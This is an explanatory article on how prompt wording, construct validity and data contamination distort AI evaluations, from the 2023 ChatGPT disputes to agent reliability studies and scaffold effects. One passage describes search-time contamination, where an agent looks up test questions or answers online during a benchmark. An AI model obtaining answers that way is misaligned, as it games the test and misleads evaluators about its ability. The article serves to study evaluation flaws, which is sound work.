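# Prompt sensitivity, construct validity and data contamination in evaluating AI agents

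## The three threats and the 2023 disputes over ChatGPT

Prompt sensitivity, poor construct validity and data contamination can each make an AI system's test score misleading. The score may depend on how the question was worded, the test may measure something other than the ability it is named for, or the system may already have been exposed to the answers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University grouped the three problems together in *Evaluating LLMs is a minefield*, a talk they gave on 4 October 2023 and released through their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They drew the problems from three public arguments about ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which runs on a large language model (LLM).

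Chatbots in 2023 answered a question and stopped, but many of the systems people test today work for hours, search the web and write instructions to themselves. It is therefore unclear how much of the 2023 list of threats still applies to them.

### Benchmarks, prompts and agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare AI systems. The grader is whatever applies the rule, which can be a program, another model or a person. The makers of a task often keep a reference solution, a known correct answer that proves the task is solvable. In coding benchmarks, this is usually the fix a human programmer originally wrote. The prompt is the text a model receives, including the task instruction, any standing instructions and the descriptions of the tools it may use.

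An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, planning, using tools and reading the results until it finishes the task. The software around the model, which supplies the prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules, is called the scaffold, or harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that testing an agent means testing the scaffold and model together. A score therefore describes one combination of model, scaffold and effort setting. The effort setting controls how much work the model does before it answers.

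Agent tests also need better records than chatbot tests. The log is the full record of what an agent received, did and submitted in one run. It can differ from the facts, so if an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader has to check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Runs also vary, so testers repeat them. One measure of reliability is pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all k runs. An agent that succeeds at a task three times out of four will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

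### Was GPT-4 getting worse?

In the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that the product had gotten worse, and a paper seemed to prove them right. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* recounted headlines asking whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

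The most striking result concerned prime numbers. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 questions such as "Is 17077 a prime number?" and told it to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). Its accuracy fell steeply between March and June, but all 500 numbers in the first version of the paper were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed this and tried 500 composite numbers. They reported in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Much of the apparent decline was therefore a change in the model's default answer, which on a list of only primes can move accuracy from nearly perfect to nearly zero even if neither version tests whether the numbers are prime.

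Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's June score is close to the 50% that a model would get on a balanced list by always giving the same answer. Its March score is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that all the versions were equally bad. The results probably differ because the two teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30 to prevent shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues sampled at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composites have such a factor. The March version could handle numbers like these, and correctly recognized that 16450 is not prime because it is even and that 9175 is not prime because it is divisible by 5.

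By June the model had stopped writing out its working, and its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to about four, the length of "[No]". The instruction to reason step by step had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March, but it made practically no difference in June because the model did not follow it.

For the code test, Chen and colleagues submitted GPT-4's unedited answers to 50 recent "easy" problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, to the site's automatic judge. The judge accepted 52% of the March answers and 10% of the June answers. The June version had started to wrap its code in punctuation marks that format code for display on a web page, and the judge could not run files containing them. Once the researchers stripped out the extra text, the June version passed 70%, against 52% for March, so GPT-4 had become better at the problems even though its original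 score fell.

Narayanan and Kapoor based their general explanation on how companies make these models. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is slow and expensive and which the developer does not repeat. Fine-tuning comes afterwards, is much cheaper and happens regularly. It shapes how the model behaves, so it can bring out a capability or suppress it. On this account, capabilities should have stayed roughly stable between March and June while behaviour changed. The code problems provide direct evidence for this, since the rejected answers contained the correct programs. The evidence from the prime-number test is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor held that slightly different prompts would bring the ability out, but they reported no such prompt for this test. They also doubted that there was much ability to lose, since even the March version often listed a number's possible divisors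 and then declared it prime without dividing by any of them.

A product built around GPT-4's March behavior could still break in June, whether or not the model had lost any ability. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

The underlying problem is called prompt sensitivity, a change in a score when the wording or format of a prompt changes but its meaning does not. Chen and colleagues instead kept the prompt fixed while the model changed. When they asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets, its compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5% only because the June version used a capital letter.

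### Did ChatGPT have a liberal bias?

A second paper from the same summer, *More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023), drew even more attention. Motoki and colleagues gave ChatGPT the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people", each answered on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. They collected ChatGPT's default answers, then its answers when told to impersonate an average Democrat or an average Republican. They did this 100 times with the statements in random order and compared the averages. The default answers correlated at 0.96 with the Democrat's and at −0.12 with the Republican's, the latter too weak to distinguish from zero. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT had a strong and systematic bias to the left.

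In AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, Narayanan and Kapoor reported asking ChatGPT for its opinion on the same 62 statements. GPT-4 refused to give an opinion on 52 of them and answered directly on 5. On the other 5, it disclaimed any personal opinion and then offered a view. GPT-3.5 refused on 33 and answered directly on 24. When Narayanan and Kapoor made the models pick a multiple-choice option, both answered directly about 80% of the time.

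The original study had no refusals because its prompt told the model to choose one of the four options, omit any explanation, and return each result as four items separated by vertical bars: the statement, the model's choice, an average Democrat's choice and an average Republican's choice. Narayanan and Kapoor guessed that OpenAI had trained its models to follow strict formatting requests because such requests usually come from other software, which would crash on a refusal. They also objected that Motoki and colleagues had tested an older model, text-davinci-003, rather than the ones then running in ChatGPT.

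That last objection mattered less than it seemed, because Colin Fraser got the same general result from ChatGPT itself. He also found that the model agreed with the Democrat more often only when "Democrat" came before "Republican" in the prompt. When the order was reversed, it leaned Republican, according to Fraser's posts, which the blog Birchtree reproduced in *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs*. The order of the names doesn't change the meaning of the prompt, so this is a nearly pure case of prompt sensitivity. Repeating the prompt a hundred times does not help, because repetition averages out random noise but not an error that the prompt introduces in every run.

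In a larger follow-up, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) came to much the same view of the format. They found 12 earlier works that had given language models this questionnaire, 10 of which used prompts meant to force a choice. When the team showed ten models the four options without requiring them to pick one, even the most compliant model gave an unusable answer to about a quarter of the statements, and three of the four GPT models tested never gave a usable one. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, 95 stressed that the model could not hold an opinion and 63 set out arguments for both sides, which is a sensible response that the questionnaire cannot record.

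Röttger and colleagues then pressed the models to choose an option. The mildest prompt asked for only an option's label; the harshest added that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, but the two GPT-4 versions hardly ever did. A few months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had got direct answers from GPT-4 four times out of five, so the effect of forcing depends on who does it and how. Small rewordings also changed the answers, as did letting the models reply at length. Röttger and colleagues recommended tests that resemble real use and modest claims about particular settings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still used the questionnaire, partly because so many other studies had.

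Even if a wording produced stable answers, it would still be unclear what they measured. A construct is the ability or trait that a test is meant to capture, such as political bias or software engineering skill, and construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects it. People worry about biased chatbots because a chatbot might nudge millions of users in open conversation, but users do not normally give it a questionnaire. In the talk, Narayanan and Kapoor hypothesized that a chatbot's political bias does not exist as a construct independently of a population of users. On this view, the bias that matters depends on what people ask, how they ask it and what they do with the reply, so no set of questions put to the model in isolation could reveal it. Researchers would need to observe real use, so the pair called on AI companies to publish transparency reports and on researchers to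 build collections of real conversations.

PsyPost's *Scientists reveal ChatGPT's left-wing bias and how to jailbreak it* reported that Motoki later studied longer text written by ChatGPT. It again leaned left overall, though it leaned right on some topics, such as American military supremacy. The lean therefore does not come only from the forced choice, which counts against the strongest reading of the hypothesis. Still, researchers chose the topics, and users might have asked about other things. In a separate experiment, University of Washington researchers had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from an ordinary ChatGPT, a version with a liberal bias or a version with a conservative one. Members of both parties tended to shift towards the bias of the version they had talked to. Since the researchers supplied the bias, the experiment cannot show how biased the ordinary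 product is. It does show that researchers can measure an effect on users, and that a questionnaire is a poor substitute for doing so.

### What did GPT-4's exam results measure?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it emphasized the model's results on professional exams, including a reported 90th-percentile score on the US bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor raised two separate objections in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*.

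The more familiar objection was contamination, meaning the exposure of a model to test questions or answers during training. The evidence came from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests and regularly publishes new problems. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Horace He found that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent easy ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then traced the drop to a period of about a week. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. It could also produce a link to the contest a problem came from when given only the problem's title. It had no internet access at the time, so the links must have come from its training data.

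Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) extended the twenty-problem comparison to about 8,000 problems in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They counted how often each Codeforces problem appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code, as a rough guide to how often a model might have seen it. For problems from before the cutoff, GPT-4's odds of passing a test rose by 4.5% with each unit on a logarithmic scale of those mentions. For later problems, the mentions made no difference. On Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles, the odds rose by 47.8% per unit before the cutoff, and GPT-4 solved none of the seventy-odd puzzles published afterwards. Roberts and colleagues could not rule out that something else had also changed over time. Recall did not fully explain GPT-4's performance either, since it still did better on easy Codeforces problems than on hard ones after the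 cutoff, as people do.

Less of this carries over to the bar exam than one might think. OpenAI's own Codeforces score came from recent problems and was accordingly poor, but nobody had a clean way to sort the other exams' questions by date. OpenAI had checked for overlap by taking three random 50-character snippets from each question and searching the training data for an exact match, a method that misses any question with the names or numbers changed. However, the company appears to have used a newly written bar exam. The memorised coding problems were good reason to suspect the exam marks, but the suspicion was neither confirmed nor ruled out.

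The other objection is that tests designed for humans lack construct validity when applied to bots, a wording Narayanan and Kapoor credited to the linguist Emily Bender. This objection would hold even if GPT-4 had never seen any of the questions. To the extent that a bar exam works, it does so because a person who can answer the questions has usually learned to reason about law and will use that reasoning at work. A model may reach the same answers by a shallower method, because it has read an enormous number of similar questions. Bar exams also reward knowledge of the subject more than practical skill, and knowledge is where language models are strongest.

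Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that a test is valid only under certain assumptions about the test-taker, and that assumptions about human minds may not hold for a language model. Their example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Michal Kosinski gave GPT-3 stories psychologists use to test whether children understand false beliefs, and it did about as well as a nine-year-old. Tomer Ullman then changed the stories slightly without changing the reasoning they required, and performance dropped badly. Children's results on the original stories are good evidence of the ability because we have independent reasons to think children have it, whereas the only evidence that GPT-3 had it was the score itself.

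Millière and Buckner add that performance can understate ability as well as overstate it. People make slips in things they know how to do, and a model's failure need not mean that it lacks the ability either. GPT-4's rejected code is a fair example. In the talk, Narayanan and Kapoor made a stronger sceptical claim, that we learn almost nothing from giving language models exams designed for humans. This goes beyond their evidence, because they had a good argument for expecting exam marks to be a poor guide to professional work but did not compare the two.

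OpenAI has long since replaced the models behind all these results, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do, but the reasons they went wrong are still relevant.

### Three ways to fail, one at a time

In practice the threats often occur together. A model that has memorised a question may fail when someone rewords it, so sensitivity to wording can be a symptom of contamination. But the threats are distinct, and a test can have one without the others. Suppose a firm wants to know whether a model can do bookkeeping. It writes 300 invoices from scratch, shows them to nobody, and asks the model to add up each one. The model gets 99% right, and does equally well under a dozen different phrasings of the instruction. The test has no problem with contamination or prompt sensitivity, but it lacks construct validity because it measures only addition. Bookkeepers also decide which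 account a payment belongs to and notice when a receipt is missing.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one threat can leave the others unchanged. Chen and colleagues chose recent LeetCode problems to avoid contamination, but a few formatting marks still made an improvement look like a sharp decline.

### Who writes the text in an agent test

In the disputes over ChatGPT, a researcher typed a prompt and the model replied. The prompt was the only text to worry about, and the researcher could reword it at will. An agent test contains several layers of text written by different authors.

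In an early example from the same 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4 inside a ready-made agent from LangChain, a popular software framework. The agent searched Wikipedia to answer questions that need more than one source. It matched the correct answer 1.2% of the time in March and 37.8% in June. In one of the March failures, GPT-4 had found that both politicians in the question were Democrats, but it did not reply in the layout that the scaffold's prompt asked for, so the scaffold returned an error message instead of the answer. The problem was in the prompt, which LangChain's makers had written, rather than in the benchmark's question.

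Newer agents add layers of their own. In 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a scaffold for building software in which one agent plans, a second writes the code and a third checks it. The engineer's request was a single sentence asking for a tool for making retro-style video games.

| Text | Author | In the game-maker run |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The benchmark's makers, or in ordinary use the user | One sentence asking for a game maker with a level editor, a sprite editor and a play mode |
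| Standing prompts, tool descriptions, format rules | The developer of the scaffold | Instructions telling the planner to be ambitious about scope; criteria for the checking agent |
| Plans, notes, briefs to helper agents | The agents themselves | A plan with 16 features in ten stages; written agreements on what would count as finished, with 27 criteria for one stage alone |

Other text comes from outside: the web pages, files and tool results that an agent reads while it works and, in some tests, the messages of a simulated customer. This text makes a new form of contamination possible. Narayanan and Kapoor could conclude that GPT-4 had memorised its coding problems because it had no way to look them up, but an agent with a browser can search for them. In search-time contamination, an agent finds test questions or answers during the test, either online or in its working files. This can happen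 even with problems that were not in the model's training data.

The agents therefore wrote most of the instructions, by volume, that guided the game maker. This might make the human's exact words less important, since a planner that turns one sentence into 16 features could well produce a similar plan from a slightly different sentence. Testers also increasingly use custom data, meaning material made or held back for one evaluation and not publicly available beforehand. This might reduce contamination, since a model cannot have memorised what did not exist when it was trained.

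There are reasons to doubt that self-written prompts and custom data remove the three threats, which may reappear in parts of the test that nobody thought to check. The planner was ambitious because a developer had told it to be. In a related experiment on web design, the Anthropic engineer put the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" into the criteria, and the designs began to converge on one look, which the engineer had not fully anticipated. Agents also write different plans on different runs, so the wording varies even when no human changes it. Custom data did not solve the bookkeeping firm's problem either, because its invoices were new but the test still did not measure bookkeeping.

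## Rewording the same instruction for chatbots and agents

### The 76-point gap

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the content of each prompt and changed only its separators, casing and spacing. For example, "Passage: ... Answer: ..." might become "PASSAGE - ... ANSWER - ...". On one task, LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, was 76 percentage points more accurate with its best format than with its worst.

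Sclar and colleagues found such extremes through a deliberate search. They wrote a small grammar that combines layout choices into plausible formats, sampled formats from it, and searched the sample for the highest and lowest scores. Testing every format on every question would have taken too many model runs, so they used a multi-armed bandit algorithm. It tries each format on a few questions, then uses the remaining runs on the formats that seem likely to be the best or the worst.

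This is a sensible way to find out how bad the problem can get, but it is a poor measure of what happens when someone swaps one ordinary format for another. Suppose formats shift a model's score at random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. Two formats picked at random will differ by about 3.4 points on average. The best and worst of 10 will differ by about 9 points, and the best and worst of 100 by about 15, although the model is equally sensitive in all three cases. The 76-point gap is also the largest across dozens of tasks and several models. The median gap in the same paper, from ten formats per task, was about 7.5 points, which is still enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

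### Sensitive models or brittle scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested four small open models and three commercial ones on six benchmarks, using 12 templates for each benchmark. The templates vary the wording of the instructions and the layout of the answer options, but not the question.

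One possible cause of sensitivity to wording is log-likelihood scoring, a common method for multiple-choice tests. Software checks how probable the model makes each permitted answer, such as "A" or "B", as the next piece of text and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, without looking at the reply the model would write. A model that would begin its reply with "The correct answer is" may give every letter a tiny probability at that point. Which letter is most probable can then depend on the layout of the prompt, even if the model would have gone on to write the right answer.

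Rigid answer matching also causes scoring errors in written replies. The scoring program extracts the answer using a fixed pattern, or counts the words the reply shares with a reference answer, so a correct reply in different words loses marks. Rewording the prompt changes how the model phrases its replies, which changes the score even though the answers are equally good. GPT-4's rejected LeetCode programs are another example of this problem.

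Hua and colleagues compared these methods with using a model as a judge. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was given the question, the correct answer and the reply, and judged whether the reply meant the same thing as the correct answer. Under log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, depending on the template. Guessing among four options would give 25%. The standard deviation across templates was 0.28 with log-likelihood scoring and 0.005 with the model judge. A second judge model gave nearly identical results.

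Rankings also became more stable on ARC-Challenge, where the average correlation between the rankings of the four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 (1 means the same order every time). On GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the order still depended heavily on the template. Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for GPQA, but that figure includes the three commercial models, and a wider spread of ability makes any ranking more stable.

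Rankings can also be stable without a language model as judge. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, the ordinary scoring program already accepted equivalent expressions, and rankings were as stable with it (0.96) as with the model judge.

People checked one model's answers to a sample of 300 questions under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that the template hardly matters, but on the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the model was right. On GPQA the figure was 48%. The average score can remain stable because the questions a model gains under a new template roughly offset the ones it loses. A stable average is good enough for comparing models, but for someone who asks a question once, the wording may still determine whether the answer is right.

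### Why the probabilities move at all

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, explain mathematically what happens inside the model. A language model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space, and each layer of the network moves the point. Liu and Chu examine how much the probability of the correct next word can differ between two prompts that have the same meaning but are represented by different points.

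They use a Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a complicated function near a known point. Over a short distance, the change in a function is roughly its slope multiplied by the distance travelled, as on a hillside. This gives a ceiling:

change in log probability ≤ steepness of the function × distance between the two prompts

If the distance between prompts with the same meaning shrank towards zero inside a model, their wording could not matter. Image classifiers do something like this with pictures of the same kind of object, at least through most of their layers. Liu and Chu found the reverse in language models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between same-meaning prompts grew from nearly 0 to about 70 across the network's layers. The slope became gentler, but not by enough to offset this growth, so the ceiling rose.

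A high ceiling allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one, and the approximation becomes less reliable as the points move apart. Liu and Chu do have some direct evidence that the ceiling is related to prompt sensitivity, since it correlates strongly with an existing measure of it. Sensitivity also fell when they made the two internal states identical at a chosen layer. This second result is less impressive, because making the states identical should make the outputs more similar anyway.

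Their models were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and most of the tests were multiple-choice. They track the probability of the correct option, which is close to the quantity that Hua and colleagues say makes a poor score. The two papers are compatible because probabilities can shift with every template while the model still writes the right answer.

### Fifteen models as agents

An agent acts on its reading of an instruction, so a small misunderstanding at the start could send it to the wrong websites for the next twenty steps. It also has chances to notice the mistake and recover. Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton measured the net effect in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

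Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions with short factual answers, which an agent finds by browsing the web, reading files and running code. Its answer must match the reference answer exactly, apart from minor formatting. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent works for an airline, talking to a customer played by another language model and changing bookings. The grader compares the final database with the correct one. They used 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

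The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations, missing capitals and sentence fragments. In τ-bench, they also told the simulated customer to keep up this style throughout the conversation. They ran each original task five times as well, to see how much the results varied without any changes to the task.

Their measure of prompt robustness compares the two accuracies:

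prompt robustness = min(accuracy on paraphrases ÷ accuracy on the original wording, 1)

An agent that solves 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the reworded ones scores 0.72 ÷ 0.80 = 0.90, meaning its success rate is a tenth lower on the reworded tasks.

On GAIA, the scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The table shows seven of the models. Its figures come from the team's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, including the site's results for GAIA, Google's models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. Values marked ≈ are calculated from averages over the two benchmarks and may be off by 0.01 or 0.02.

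| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA prompt robustness | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.88 | 80.8% | ≈0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.86 | 82.1% | ≈0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.91 | 79.5% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.82 | 71.8% | ≈0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.69 | 59.0% | ≈0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.73 | 60.3% | 0.87 |
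| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.66 | 20.5% | 1.00 |

Newer models generally did better than their predecessors. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost a third of its GAIA successes when the questions were reworded in a hurried user's style, while Gemini 3.5 Flash lost an eighth. GPT-5.5 also improved on GPT-5.2. None of these losses is close to the 76-point gap of 2023, but Rabanser and colleagues averaged over five paraphrases instead of looking for the worst one.

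Rabanser and colleagues report that most leading models coped well with rewording on τ-bench, but several struggled on GAIA. They suggest that an airline agent on τ-bench has only a few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas a GAIA agent may start an entirely different search. The two Gemini Pro models were exceptions, losing about as much on τ-bench as on GAIA.

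Scoring may also account for part of the difference between the benchmarks. τ-bench grades only the database, so the phrasing of the agent's replies cannot lower its score. GAIA requires an exact match, and a casually worded question might lead the agent to give a correct answer in a form that the grader rejects. Hua and colleagues found this artifact in chatbot tests. Regrading the GAIA answers by hand or with a model would show how much it contributes to the difference.

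### What the ratio leaves out

Claude 3 Haiku solved about a fifth of the τ-bench tasks and got a perfect score for prompt robustness. An agent that solves few tasks has few successes to lose when the prompt is reworded. Because the score is capped at 1, Haiku would get the same score whether it solved 20% or 35% of the reworded tasks. The cap therefore hides prompt sensitivity when the new wording helps. An agent can also score 1.00 if it fails five tasks it used to solve and solves five it used to fail, like the chatbots whose average stayed the same while individual answers changed.

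Small losses are also hard to interpret when a benchmark has few tasks. With 26 tasks, each is worth 3.8 percentage points, so an agent at 80% that fails one more task after rewording drops to about 76%, and its prompt robustness falls to 0.95. On GAIA, one task is worth 0.6 points.

Prompt robustness is one of the study's twelve metrics, which cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at identifying which tasks they had failed.

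Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would automatically be consistent, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Overall reliability has improved slowly partly because of how it is scored. It averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and two of the three robustness scores had little room to rise because they were already near their maximum for most models.

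### Did agents handle broken tools better than new wording?

Those two scores cover failing tools and changes to the format of data and tools, such as renamed fields. Rabanser and colleagues found it counterintuitive that agents coped with real technical failures but struggled with superficial rewording. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy under tool faults, but only two did under rewording. GPT-5.2 was the exception, scoring 0.62 under faults and 0.73 under rewording.

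The two tests were not equally severe, though. The published procedure injects a fault into 20% of tool calls, but the test software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail:

0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.021

That is about one call in 48. An agent that makes 20 calls per task would encounter no injected faults in about two-thirds of its tasks, whereas the rewording affected every task. Nine-tenths of the faults were also failures the agent could see, such as timeouts and server errors, but a misread instruction produces no error message.

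Agents may still be better at handling faults than at handling rewording, but this comparison cannot establish that because there is no obvious way to equate a number of typos with a number of timeouts. A fairer test would at least raise the fault rate until most tasks contained several faults that reached the agent. The result also depends on which technical disturbance is tested. On τ-bench, rewording did not reduce GPT-5.5's successes, but changing the format of the airline's data and tools reduced them by about 8%.

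### Run-to-run noise

Temperature controls the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever the model allowed it, but results still differed between runs of the same prompt. They score outcome consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that an agent always or never solves scores 1, and a task it solves four times out of five scores 0.36.

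This noise makes the τ-bench figures less reliable. GPT-5.2's accuracy of 60.3% corresponds to 47 successes in 78 attempts, which implies three runs of the 26 tasks, although the paper states five. Its prompt robustness of 0.872 then corresponds to 41 successes on the reworded prompts, six fewer. Given its outcome consistency of 0.795, the difference in successes between two batches of 78 attempts with identical prompts would have a standard deviation of about 3.5. Chance alone would produce a loss of six or more about once in 25 comparisons, so one such result among the study's 15 models would not be surprising.

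The cap makes matters worse by biasing the score downward. If rewording had no effect, the paraphrased runs would still come out ahead by chance about half the time, but they would score exactly 1, while shortfalls would count in full. For an agent as variable as GPT-5.2, the average score would be about 0.97 even with no sensitivity to rewording.

The GAIA results are much more convincing. With 165 tasks and five runs each, the scores of two identical batches would typically differ by only a percentage point or two. With the reworded questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 46.7% to about 32%, Gemini 3.5 Flash from 79.2% to about 70%, and GPT-5.5 from 62.8% to about 57%. These drops are too large to be noise, so something about the reworded questions made them harder for these agents.

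### Did the meaning stay the same?

The rewording might have changed the meaning of some instructions. Rabanser and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to preserve every piece of information, but the only filter they describe removed stray formatting and versions shorter than ten characters. One of their sample questions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase names both France and Paris, which gives away the first steps of the answer. In another sample, from a stronger setting that the main results did not use, a traveller's three "checked bags" become three bags that he will have with him, a difference that an airline agent may need to know about.

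Errors like these can raise or lower the score. A paraphrase that drops a detail makes the task harder or even impossible, and the failure counts against the agent. A paraphrase that supplies part of the answer makes the task easier and can offset a real drop in the score elsewhere.

In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) controlled the rewording more tightly. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores whose instructions follow fixed templates such as "put a book in sidetable", and produced 6,554 paraphrases of 29 types by varying the action and the objects separately. Given the paraphrases, agents built on models with 1.5 to 24 billion parameters completed 21% to 52% fewer tasks.

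Most of the drop in performance came from synonyms for objects, as in "put a novel in the end table". The 7-billion-parameter models could match the new names to the original ones nearly 80% of the time when they had the full list of labels, but during the task they often failed to pick up the right object when it was in view. Agents fine-tuned for ALFWorld picked up a visible target in more than 90% of steps when the instruction used its original name, but in only 20% to 56% when it used a synonym.

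Some of this behavior is defensible. Not every book is a novel, so an agent that has seen a "book" but still has six drawers to open has some reason to keep looking. Kim and colleagues recognize this difficulty and treat it as a problem of deciding when to stop searching. Other paraphrases are less clearly equivalent, such as "Is the book in the sidetable yet?", which is an odd way to ask someone to put it there.

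Still, the experiment shows that a fixed wording can inflate some systems' scores more than others'. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter agent beat a general model twice its size by 13.7 percentage points on the original instructions but by only 1.7 on the paraphrases. It had been trained on the same templates used in the test, so part of its lead came from familiarity with the phrasing. The ALFWorld percentages don't apply to the models in Rabanser and colleagues' study, which are far larger and mostly lost much less.

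Familiarity could also affect results on GAIA, because its questions and answers are available online and an agent can search for a question's exact words. Princeton's final version blocked several routes to the answers, including common sites that host copies, but this does not remove what a model learned in training.

### One scaffold per benchmark

Rabanser and colleagues ran every model on a given benchmark in the same scaffold, and they warn that other scaffolds could produce quite different reliability profiles. Kim and colleagues changed the scaffold by adding a small program that compares the objects named in the instruction with the labels the agent has seen so far. Once a match looks likely enough, the program replaces the user's word with the environment's. This raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's success on the reworded tasks from 61.8% to 77.4% without changing the model.

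GPT-5.2's 0.73 on GAIA therefore applies to GPT-5.2 running inside Princeton's general-purpose scaffold. The paraphrases also covered only the task and the customer's messages, while the scaffold's standing instructions kept their original wording.

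## The same model under different scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Rewording the task changes only a small part of what an agent reads. Most of the rest, including the standing instructions and tool descriptions, comes from its scaffold. The scaffold also controls which earlier messages the model still sees, how it learns that a command failed, whether a failed step is retried, and when the run ends.

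Some failures come directly from the scaffold's instructions. The instructions for AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, are to return a blank answer if the information cannot be found, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) that models sometimes submitted an explanation of why they had no answer, which lowered their scores.

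The scaffold's rules for handling errors matter too. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 worked out how to repair a payments program, then sent the same malformed edit command four times. Its scaffold, OpenHands, ends a run after repeated identical failures, so the agent never wrote any code. The same repair design passed in two other scaffolds.

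Changing the scaffold is therefore a bigger intervention than changing the wording, because it changes the tools and rules as well. It also raises a problem of construct validity, since people tend to read agent scores as facts about models, and a score that depends heavily on the scaffold is a poor measure of the model.

### Nine benchmarks with interchangeable scaffolds

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) at Princeton partly because most published agent scores were not comparable. They found that earlier work had run at least four of their models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks they chose. HAL's software keeps the scaffold separate from the benchmark, so anyone can add a new scaffold through a short Python function. It also records every model call and its cost. The first round covered 21,730 runs of nine models on coding, web browsing,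 scientific research and customer service, and cost about $40,000.

Most of the scaffolds were each designed for a single benchmark. The team also ran a "generalist" scaffold on three benchmarks, using the same tools and prompts for all three. A model in this scaffold does everything by writing Python code, so to search the web it has to write and run a program.

The specialist scaffolds scored higher than the generalist in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, which has 50 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research by running its code. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

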